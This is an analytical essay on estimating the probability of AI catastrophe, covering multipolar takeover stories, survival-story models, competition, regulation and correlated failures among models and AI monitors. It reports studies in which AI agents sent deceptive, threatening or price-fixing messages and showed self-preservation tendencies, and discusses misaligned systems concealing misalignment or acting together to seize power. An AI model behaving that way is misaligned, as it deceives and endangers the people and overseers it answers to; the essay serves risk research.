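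In the version of gradual disempowerment that Kulveit defends, AI does what its developers want and people lose control anyway. The blogger's calculation counts no further risk once alignment succeeds, which happens in 82% of futures. If competition led to permanent disempowerment in even 5% of those, it would add 4.1 percentage points, more than his entire estimate. The 5% is invented, and Davidson would presumably choose something much lower, but even a small risk matters when it applies to so many futures.

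Even if most powerful AI systems are aligned, people's safety depends partly on what weapons are available. Harms paraphrased the stage about ordinary training as saying that the large majority of powerful AI systems turn out aligned, and the blogger agreed with the paraphrase. Harms pointed out that one power-hungry exception might still hold humanity hostage with an engineered organism if attacking is much easier than defending.

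Other multipolar stories do involve misaligned AI, including Part II of Christiano's account and Critch's Production Web, so the 2.6% should in principle include them. But two of the blogger's stages fit these stories badly. He expected near-disasters to alert people, while in these stories the economy often seems healthy until late. He also allowed a 20% chance that AI couldn't defeat humanity, partly because it might need experiments too conspicuous to hide, but AI systems that already run the factories with their owners' permission wouldn't need to hide such experiments.

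The blogger gave a separate 8% to catastrophes in which people misuse AI. If these don't overlap with the 2.6%, his total is 10.6%, so quoting 2.6% as his estimate of all AI catastrophe would understate his view by a factor of about four. The 8% doesn't clearly include gradual disempowerment either, since misuse normally involves someone who wants to seize power or do harm.

### Four survival stories

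Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also calculate the chance of doom as the chance that several ways to survive all fail, but they are more pessimistic. They describe four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, and in a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy them.

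They compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a disaster happens only if it passes through a hole in every slice. As in the blogger's calculation, each probability is conditional on the previous layers having failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
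| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist gives each layer nine times the pessimist's chance of success, but the pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues think that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. They point out that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving humanity needs at least 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%.

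Their estimate isn't directly comparable with the blogger's. They consider a period of a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as doom, but not loss of political control alone. Small risks add up over that long, which is one reason they doubt that oversight could work. Their four rows of moderate or low numbers are also only illustrative. Giving every layer 50%, a habit Soares criticised in Carlsmith's report, produces 6.25% with four layers and would produce 3.1% with five.

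### Are the holes independent?

Cappelen and colleagues say that humanity's prospects depend on whether the holes in each layer are independent. They argue that the challenges facing each story are "structurally independent". For instance, technical progress threatens the technical plateau, and international rivalry threatens a ban. But they also acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Both rely on fallible people and tools, and AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder to align and control.

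Their formula allows for this overlap, because the probability for oversight already assumes that alignment has failed. But their example, which sets every probability at 50%, does not show how large the adjustment should be. Grossi (2025) tried to estimate it in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an earlier version of the paper. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of oversight's chance of success depends on aligned AI, the failure of alignment reduces that chance from 50% to 25%, and the probability of doom rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third depends on aligned AI and another third on a research ban, the failure of both reduces oversight's chance to about 17%, and the probability of doom rises to 10.4%.

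The direction of Grossi's correction is convincing, but its size depends on how he divides oversight into kinds and on his assumption that they are equally likely. He also says that a failed attempt to ban AI could make oversight worse, because safety research might lose its funding while AI kept improving itself. The layers don't represent this effect of a failed ban on the later odds.

### When missing stories lower the risk

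The philosopher Leonard Dung raised the opposite worry to Harms's, that Cappelen and colleagues' method makes doom look too likely if they have overlooked a way to survive. His example is a multipolar world with many superhuman systems, some of them completely beyond the control of humans and other AI. Some or all of the systems are misaligned, but each is too weak to take over while the others might stop it. Similarly, no single person has been able to destroy humanity, and people who might want to would struggle to organise a large enough group.

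The original paper had treated this as an extreme case of oversight. Dung replied that putting a story in a category doesn't help if nobody thinks about it when choosing the category's probability. Adding a catch-all layer for unknown survival stories doesn't solve the problem either. Grossi calculates that a catch-all with a 50% chance of working would halve the probability of doom from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the catch-all instead contained four stories with a 50% chance each, the probability would fall to 0.4%. An optimist can therefore lower the estimate by listing more safeguards, just as Yudkowsky's motivated sceptic does by listing more stages.

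In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accepted multipolar outcomes as a fifth survival story. They described a simple model in which having many AI systems is safer. If each system has a 50% chance of being aligned, a single dominant system gives humanity a 50% chance of survival. With many systems, about half would be aligned, and if all of them bargained peacefully, the aligned half could secure about half the world's resources for people. But the systems might fight, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity, or the aligned ones might be less capable. They concluded that it is hard to say whether one dominant system or many would be safer.

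They also agreed with Dung that their figure is, in principle, an upper limit on the risk, though they doubted that they had missed much. Dung recommended combining it with a lower limit, calculated by adding up the probabilities of distinct stories of destruction and adjusting for overlap. If the lower limit exceeded the upper one, at least one estimate would be wrong.

An upper limit of this kind is valid only if every "survival story" ends in survival. Cappelen and colleagues define alignment by its result, so a future in which obedient AI left people without autonomy wouldn't count as a success. But they deliberately set aside how destruction would happen, including whether it might come through gradual economic disempowerment. A reader who gives alignment a 50% chance but considers only whether AI will obey its developers has counted some futures without human autonomy as safe, and the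 result may be too low.

The blogger's 2.6% overstates the danger from misaligned AI if he overlooked ways to stop such AI, such as rival systems keeping one another in check. It also leaves out misuse and the disasters that could follow successful alignment, so it is too low as an estimate of all AI catastrophe.

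## How the four premises depend on one another

Rival AI systems can keep one another in check only if they don't all fail in the same way. To judge how having many owners would affect safety, a forecaster therefore needs to know how similar the owners' systems are. The other premises are linked in similar ways, and the table gives the likely direction of the correlation for each of the six pairs.

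| Pair | Likely correlation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff and many owners | Positive | Rivals have time to catch up |
| Slow takeoff and weak regulation | Negative | Governments have time to act, and strict rules slow AI down |
| Many owners and weak regulation | Positive | Countries and companies fear falling behind |
| Many owners and independent goals | Weakly positive | Competitors cut corners on safety |
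| Weak regulation and independent goals | Positive, unless misbehaviour is obvious early | Nobody makes companies look for misalignment |
| Slow takeoff and independent goals | Weakly negative | Researchers have time to find and fix problems |

The directions of these dependencies are judgments. We can't observe many AI takeoffs and count how often two premises hold together, so the evidence is mostly about whether each mechanism works.

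### Slow takeoff and many owners

Slow takeoff should make it more likely that several owners hold powerful AI throughout. A company six months behind the leader can catch up during a takeoff that lasts four years, but if takeoff lasts two months, the leader finishes before that company begins its own.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even in a slow takeoff, one project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological lead large enough to take over the world. He accepted Christiano's prediction that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo's own takeover story combines a slow takeoff with a single winner.

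Kokotajlo estimated that in the industrial era, a lead of about 30 years was often enough to give this advantage. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he gave the Germany of 1939 about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Technology companies often have such leads. He thought an AI company could keep one by hoarding its discoveries, because spying and leaks wouldn't speed up as much as research. He put the chance that a slow takeoff would give some project this advantage at 30% or more.

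The premise of many owners fails as soon as one owner can overrule the rest, even if it never does. Kokotajlo's 2019 estimate therefore implies that the premise has at most a 70% chance of holding in a slow takeoff.

Christiano replied in the comments that a project that keeps its ideas to itself loses access to everyone else's. A project needs chips, energy, data and other companies' private methods, and gets them by trading. Once AI is very valuable, companies that sell it should grow much faster than a company that only uses it in-house. Another commenter noted that a company can sell the use of a system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project.

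He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 secret discoveries and its rivals make 100 a year, so the company is a year ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rivals need only about five weeks to make those 100 discoveries, and the company would need 1,000 secrets to stay a year ahead.

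Kokotajlo compared competing AI projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap remains three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind pushing both cars, which represents public research, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. "My original argument was wrong," he wrote, and he now thought there was a strong force against any single winner if progress is widely shared. His correction supports the positive correlation that his first post had questioned.

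However, he still thought that a lead of four months to three years would be enough, and that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. This matters more now that AI does some of the research. If a company's best research assistant is a model that only its own staff can use, the model speeds up that company's research but not its rivals'. A leader that starts six months ahead and works at twice its rivals' pace for a year will finish 18 months ahead, measured at their pace.

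Companies are trying to protect their leads. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, see internal data, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in order to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

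### A model in which takeoff speed cancels out

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "the polarity problem" as their name for the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. Their simplest model has two AI systems. The leader begins its takeoff first, and the rival begins after a lag, L. Each takes the same time, T, to become able to act, after which the leader needs time A to attack and the rival needs time D to build a defence. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

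T + A < L + T + D

T appears on both sides and cancels, leaving A < L + D. In this model, the length of the takeoff doesn't affect whether one system dominates.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples show how much the lag matters. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack 6 and a defence 3, the leader almost always wins. If the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence 3, the leader wins about 0.3% of the time. They tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, which would favour a single winner. They expect this partly because an attacker on a computer network needs only one weakness that the defender has missed.

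Adding more systems has the opposite effect. A would-be conqueror has to beat every rival, and it may not know whether it is in the lead. If it had an independent 80% chance against each of five rivals, it would defeat all five only about a third of the time. A world with many owners therefore has some tendency to stay that way.

The cancellation depends on the lag staying the same whatever the speed of takeoff. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that the lag could be long if AI ability grows in unpredictable jumps, and that it shrinks as more projects join the race. Gradual progress would probably produce both a slow takeoff and short lags, so the two premises would tend to hold together even if slowness itself did nothing to help rivals. A law that lengthened every company's takeoff equally would still leave the balance of power unchanged in this model.

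### Slow takeoff and weak regulation

A longer takeoff gives governments more chances to pass laws, and strict laws would themselves make the takeoff longer, so slow takeoff and weak regulation should occur together less often than if they were independent. "AI 2040", by Kokotajlo and his coauthors, proposes ways to delay superintelligence. In its scenario, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither feels it has to race. If takeoff were slow because governments had agreed to enforce limits, the premise of weak regulation would be false. The two premises can hold together only if something else slows AI down, such as a shortage of chips or a technical obstacle.

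Suppose, for illustration, that slow and fast takeoffs are equally likely, and that regulation stays weak in 50% of slow takeoffs and 70% of fast ones. Regulation is then weak in 60% of futures overall. Multiplying 50% by 60% gives a 30% chance of a slow takeoff with weak regulation, but the correct figure is 25%.

The correlation could also run the other way. Rapid progress may frighten people into acting, while gradual change gives them time to get used to each step. Extra time also helps companies that want to weaken the rules.

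Events in 2026 provide some support for each of these mechanisms. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the effect on messier work is less certain.

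Doubling the pace of research shortens the time available for lawmaking, even though it isn't a fast takeoff. In two years, a company working at double speed makes as much progress as it would have made in four, while a legislature still has only two years to pass laws. If the pace doubled again in the second year, the company would make six years' worth of progress.

Official warnings may also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. A law that takes effect only when a company reports crossing such a threshold would then start later than lawmakers intended.

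People in the AI industry had been calling for a slowdown for months by November, when AP (2026) reported METR's estimate of the acceleration. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed compulsory risk assessments, government power to block dangerous training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. These calls fit the idea that speed creates demand for regulation, but they aren't regulation, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture".

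The US government had already shown that it could act quickly. In June an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later. OpenAI initially restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

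The premise of weak regulation seems more useful if "binding limits" on deployment means limits that last, since the 19-day forced withdrawal would hardly change any of the stories. If short limits also counted, the premise could be said to have already failed in the United States. The withdrawal still weakens the argument that governments need a slow takeoff to regulate, because export controls required no new law.

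The European Union, by contrast, had time to regulate AI but postponed some of its rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, explains that an amendment to the EU's AI Act delayed duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect the day before the AI employees published their letter. If takeoff begins soon, this delay could matter as much as the content of the rules.

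One year's events can't establish a correlation, but they suggest that it is weaker than the simple argument about time implies, since a determined government can act within weeks and a hesitant one can use extra years to delay further. The more reliable part of the negative correlation comes from strict regulation's effect on the speed of takeoff.

### Many owners and weak regulation

Competition gives governments a reason to hold back from regulating. In Critch's variant with automated banks, strict countries loosen their rules or decline. Competition law may also prevent companies that want to restrain themselves from agreeing to do so together.

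In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

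A company with no rivals could slow down without consulting anyone. A company with rivals loses customers if it slows down alone, and may be sued if it agrees with the others to slow down together. Even an unsuccessful suit could make companies' lawyers wary of safety talks with rivals.

The case doesn't show that having many owners weakens regulation, though. Antitrust law restricts private agreements, while the regulation premise concerns limits that governments enforce. Companies that can't safely agree among themselves have a stronger reason to ask for a law that binds all of them, as Amodei did two months later. The obstacle to such a law is competition between countries, because no government can bind companies abroad. Twenty companies in one country may be easier to regulate than two in rival countries. Shulman's reply to Critch, that a few great powers could make a deal, therefore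 counts against the correlation between many owners and weak regulation as well as against Critch's story.

Having many owners also increases the chance of an accident that provokes regulation. If each of ten companies has a 5% chance per year of causing serious, visible harm, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will, assuming the accidents are independent. One company's carelessness could lead to strict rules for all the others. The EU's amendment includes a modest example of visible harm leading to a rule. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but it also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, starting in December 2026. The harm was easy to recognise and the ban threatened no country's position in the AI race. Limits on the most capable systems would be harder to agree on, even after an accident.

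The size of the correlation also depends on what would happen if there weren't many owners. A company strong enough to overrule every other company could probably resist regulators too. Kokotajlo imagines such a company taking control of the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism. Regulation would then be weak, and competing companies might be easier to govern. If the dominant owner were instead a government, or a close alliance of governments, it could restrict its own companies without worrying about foreign rivals. The correlation is clearly positive only when the alternative to many owners is a dominant government or alliance.

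### Many owners and independent goals

Competition may also affect what AI systems do. Companies in a race have less time to test their systems and more reason to release doubtful ones, as Shulman argued. Their systems may also learn bad behaviour from one another. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simulation in which AI agents ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. The agents' instructions told them to make a profit and neither encouraged nor forbade deception. Across 20 runs with 13 models, 12.6% of the 2,583 emails between agents contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices, and every run included at least one such email.

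An agent that had received such an email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. For an agent with a 12.6% chance of sending one, that would mean a rise to about 19%. Low stock was associated with a similar increase in the odds. More capable models were no more likely to misbehave than less capable ones. The associations may not be causal, and Li and colleagues didn't compare the emails with those of agents that had no competitors. Still, the results make it plausible that separate owners with conflicting interests could end up with systems that misbehave together without sharing a hidden goal.

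Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more optimistic about having many systems. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If many systems share power, about 10% of them will be aligned, and those could bargain on humanity's behalf or join coalitions, as small states do. They concede that people might die as bystanders in wars between AI systems, but on balance they prefer a multipolar outcome.

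Their argument assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If every company uses nearly the same methods, the systems may instead be all aligned or all misaligned. The table gives the chance that no system is aligned. In the middle column, there is a 50% chance that a single common factor decides whether all the systems are aligned, and otherwise each system's alignment is independent.

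| Number of systems | All independent | 50% chance of a common factor | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 62% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 45% | 90% |

On average, 10% of the systems are aligned in every cell of the table. If each system's alignment is independent of the others', humanity will almost certainly have some allies among 100 systems, but adding systems doesn't help if they are always either all aligned or all misaligned. The reply to Dung by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which half of many systems turn out aligned, also assumes independence.

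Sharing has a different effect on the probability of the premise itself, that many systems are misaligned. Suppose alignment usually works, and each of 100 systems has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the systems are independent, there is about a 98% chance that at least five are misaligned. If instead they are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance of any misalignment is only 10%. Shared alignment therefore makes misalignment less likely but much more dangerous when it occurs, because it leaves none of the aligned systems that could resist if failures were independent.

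### Why systems might share their alignment

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably resemble one another, even in a slow takeoff with many owners. Training a system costs far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of an existing one. A rival government might insist on building its own, but it would imitate whatever had already worked because a failed training run would be so expensive. Developers would then use the first advanced systems to help build the next ones, which would tend to inherit their alignment. Reckless small groups might eventually build something different, but by then their systems would be too weak to matter.

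If Hubinger is right, aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist at the same time, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the first advanced system is aligned. People couldn't rely on aligned AI to restrain misaligned AI, and misaligned systems would find it easier to wait and act together.

A critic replied that similar algorithms needn't produce similar alignment, because companies train their systems further on different data for different tasks. Hubinger thought this later training mostly determines which task a general system does, without changing its underlying aims. The critic also doubted that similarity would make cooperation easy. People are built alike and still fight, and even identical systems could compete if each wanted resources for itself. But the critic expected most systems to end up similarly aligned, because people would work to make them safe.

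Another reason to expect shared failures is that the theoretical causes of misalignment, such as rewarding the wrong behaviour, aren't specific to one company's training methods, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out. Severe misalignment in one company's model is therefore evidence about other companies' models, even if the companies don't copy one another, because they may face the same difficulty.

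### What correlated errors can show

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 language models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a set with more answer options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

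Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. If n forecasts have equally large errors with correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to only 1.3.

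Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the contrast may be exaggerated. Spiro calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two people who made separate random guesses close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because the outcome is the same for both. The models were also fairly old by 2026.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a broader version of this problem. Two students who think differently may still agree on many answers because they both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement between models shrank, and some became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions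 it affects look hard, and the shared errors are not counted as excess agreement. OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues compared them only with each other, but the correlation appeared once the comparison included more varied models. They also proved that for any pattern of agreement, some sufficiently flexible baseline can explain it without excess correlation.

A newer study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), uses a stricter baseline than random choice by allowing for wrong answers that many models tend to choose. It compared 38 models on ten sets of questions. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs of models that wrote in the most similar ways scored 0.167, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Diversity was therefore associated with about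 half as much shared failure, but some remained. The baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so hard questions may still account for part of the remaining agreement.

These results matter most for AI systems that check other AI systems. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when several similar systems approve the same work, their agreement may come from a shared weakness. In Kim and colleagues' data, models acting as judges rated less accurate models too highly because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. A company that buys its monitoring system from a rival supplier may therefore get less protection than it expects.

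But shared errors reveal little about shared goals. Two accountants who learned from the same faulty textbook will make the same mistakes even if only one of them is an embezzler, and two embezzlers who learned from different textbooks may make different mistakes. A multiple-choice test measures what a model knows and how it reasons, not whether it would turn against its owner if it had the chance.

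### Evidence about values

Studies of the values that models express address the question more directly, and their results are mixed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares 21 models with people in five countries. People's values varied widely within each country, while the models mostly favoured secular values and self-expression in every language tested except Hindi, where some gave more traditional answers.

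Other researchers found clear differences between companies' models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models about 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emphasised emotional depth, and models from OpenAI and xAI favoured efficiency. The requests were deliberately difficult, so models presumably agree more often in ordinary use. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that models' priorities in medical decisions varied nearly as much as those of a panel of physicians, and found no evidence that the models were all alike.

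A developer might reasonably choose any of these values. Two models can differ on whether to be blunt or comforting and still both be safe, or both be dangerous. Tests of misbehaviour are more informative. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports misalignment rates from 22% to 98% among ten model versions, with eight above 65%. Misbehaviour was therefore widespread, but its triggers differed between model families, which showed opposite tendencies in scenarios about loyalty and self-preservation.

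This evidence falls between the extremes in the table of aligned systems. Today's models share much of their training data and some of their failings, but their developers also give them recognisably different characters. This suggests that having many owners provides some protection, though much less than the calculation with independent systems implies. None of the experiments measured whether advanced systems would try to seize power at the same time if they had a real opportunity, which Christiano's influence-seeking story requires.

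### Independent goals, regulation and time

Weak regulation should make misalignment more common among the systems companies deploy. If nobody requires testing, some companies will release systems whose flaws they haven't found. Binding limits could also give researchers time to fix known flaws.

Misalignment can affect regulation in turn. Visible accidents may provoke strict rules, so misalignment and weak regulation are most likely to occur together when the misaligned systems are good at hiding their misalignment. A single well-documented case could justify rules for the whole industry, because the causes of misalignment aren't specific to one company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers explain why they don't expect the same problem in their own models.

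Slow takeoff should make misalignment less likely, because researchers have longer to study systems that are powerful but not yet overwhelming. But they would learn little from several years without incident if the systems were behaving well to conceal their misalignment. If hidden misalignment also passes from each generation of AI to the next, as in Hubinger's argument, a longer takeoff allows more generations without necessarily correcting the original fault. The critic was more hopeful, and expected that early systems would deceive people incompetently, or researchers would demonstrate the problem convincingly, before it was too late.

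Calendar time may also be a poor measure of how much safety work can be done during a takeoff. If AI speeds up alignment research as much as capability research, a short takeoff could include as much safety work as a long one. But if capability research speeds up more because its results are easier to score, alignment research might fall behind even in a takeoff that lasts several years. METR's estimate of the acceleration rests largely on tasks with clear answers, so it is weak evidence that the harder parts of alignment research are speeding up too.

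### Competition makes one premise less likely

Intense competition is the most plausible common cause of several premises. It tends to occur when there are many owners, discourages governments from acting alone, and gives developers a reason to neglect alignment. These three premises should therefore all be more likely than average when competition is fierce.

Unlike the other premises, a slow takeoff tends to become less likely with competition, because companies in a race spend heavily, use AI for AI research and avoid pauses. An agreement like the one in "AI 2040" would lengthen the takeoff, but only by ending the race and imposing limits. It is therefore a mistake to raise the probability of all four premises on the grounds that competition drives everything, since the fiercest races are likely to leave the least time between human-level and far superhuman AI.

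## A worked calculation for the four premises

Competition makes three of the premises more likely and the fourth, slow takeoff, less likely, so it takes arithmetic to find out whether their joint probability rises or falls. All the probabilities below for the premises and for catastrophe are illustrations, not forecasts.

Suppose each of the four premises (many owners, independent goals, weak regulation and slow takeoff) has a 60% chance of holding. If the premises are statistically independent, the chance that all four hold is about 13%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

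### Adding a common cause

Nuclear engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A reactor has backup pumps and valves, so a dangerous failure usually requires several parts to fail together, which would almost never happen if the failures were independent. But *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) describes an operator who tests three pumps in a row using a single procedure and leaves the valves of all three closed. The paper distinguishes this kind of failure, in which one mistake makes the next more likely, from a common-cause failure, in which an outside event disables several parts.

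Premises about AI can be linked in both ways. Having many AI owners may directly discourage governments from regulating, and strong competition is a shared cause of several premises.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of strong competition that companies and governments fail to coordinate. Each premise is 90% likely with such competition and 30% likely without it, and the premises are otherwise independent. Each premise still has a 60% chance overall, because 60% is the average of 90% and 30%. But the joint probability is much higher than before:

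P(all four) = 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ = 0.328 + 0.004 = 33%

Almost all of the 33% comes from futures with strong competition. The chain rule gives the same answer by multiplying 60% for the first premise by 75%, 84% and 88% for the second, third and fourth, each conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The probabilities rise because each true premise is further evidence of strong competition, and a forecaster who uses 60% at every step ignores that evidence. After three true premises, the chance of strong competition has risen from 50% to 96%.

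The result depends heavily on how strongly the common cause affects each premise. If each premise were 70% likely with strong competition and 50% likely without it, the joint probability would be 15%. If the figures were 100% and 20%, it would be 50%. So a defender of a multipolar story has to argue both that competition affects every premise and that the effect is large.

### Two engineering shortcuts

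Engineers often lack the data to model each link, so they have used simpler rules. The Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment from 1975, started with a range for the chance that several parts fail together. The lower end was the product of their separate probabilities, and the upper end was the smallest of those probabilities. In ordinary cases the study then took the geometric mean of the two ends, which is the square root of their product. For the four premises, this gives the square root of 0.13 × 0.6, or 28%.

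That is close to the 33% from the common-cause model, but only by coincidence. Samanta and Mitra repeat the criticism that the geometric mean is an arbitrary choice, and note that it gives too low an answer when the separate probabilities are small. For example, if four backup parts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the rule gives a chance of about 1 in 30 million that all four fail. If a tenth of each part's failures came from a shared cause that disabled all four, the true chance would be about 1 in 10,000.

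The second shortcut, the beta-factor model, uses a direct estimate of that shared fraction. Samanta and Mitra cite estimates for six types of reactor component, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. If a fifth of each premise's 60% came from a cause that made all four premises true at once, their joint probability would be about 20%. But the reactor figures are no guide to the right fraction for AI.

Both rules also assume that one failure never makes another less likely. This is reasonable for valves that one operator maintains, but some of the premises about AI probably make others less likely.

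### When one premise makes another less likely

Return to four independent premises and change one link. Suppose weak regulation is 40% likely if takeoff is slow and 90% likely if it is fast, because governments need time to act. Weak regulation still has a 60% chance overall, but the joint probability falls from 13% to about 9%:

P(all four) = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 8.6%

Competition probably makes a slow takeoff less likely, but the common-cause model assumes the opposite. Suppose a slow takeoff is 30% likely with strong competition and 90% likely without it, and the other three premises keep their original figures. The joint probability is then 12%, almost the same as if all four premises were independent.

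So multiplying the premises' probabilities can give nearly the right answer even when the premises are strongly correlated, because the correlations may cancel out. But they don't cancel out for Critch's Production Web, which doesn't need a slow takeoff. In this model, the other three premises all hold in 38% of futures, compared with 22% if they were independent. A critic who checked only the four-premise total would conclude that correlation hardly matters and badly underestimate the probability of the three-premise story.

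*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Modelling the correlations instead is laborious. Five quantities have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities have 45. Even the four premises have 16 possible patterns of true and false, so a complete description requires 15 probabilities, while the common-cause model requires only three. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling every link can add so many uncertain numbers that it defeats the purpose, which is a good reason to compare a few simple models instead.

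### From the premises to a catastrophe

The total risk includes catastrophes in futures where some premises fail, so a forecaster has to consider all 16 patterns:

P(failure) = sum over all patterns of P(pattern) × P(failure given that pattern)

Suppose catastrophe has a 30% chance if all four premises hold and a 10% chance under each of the other 15 patterns. If the premises are independent, the total risk is 0.13 × 30% plus 0.87 × 10%, or 12.6%. The table repeats this calculation for the other models. In its last column, catastrophe is impossible unless all four premises hold.

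| Illustrative model | All four premises hold | Risk if other patterns carry 10% | Risk if other patterns carry 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Slow takeoff makes weak regulation less likely | 8.6% | 11.7% | 2.6% |
| Competition favours three premises but not slow takeoff | 12.2% | 12.4% | 3.6% |
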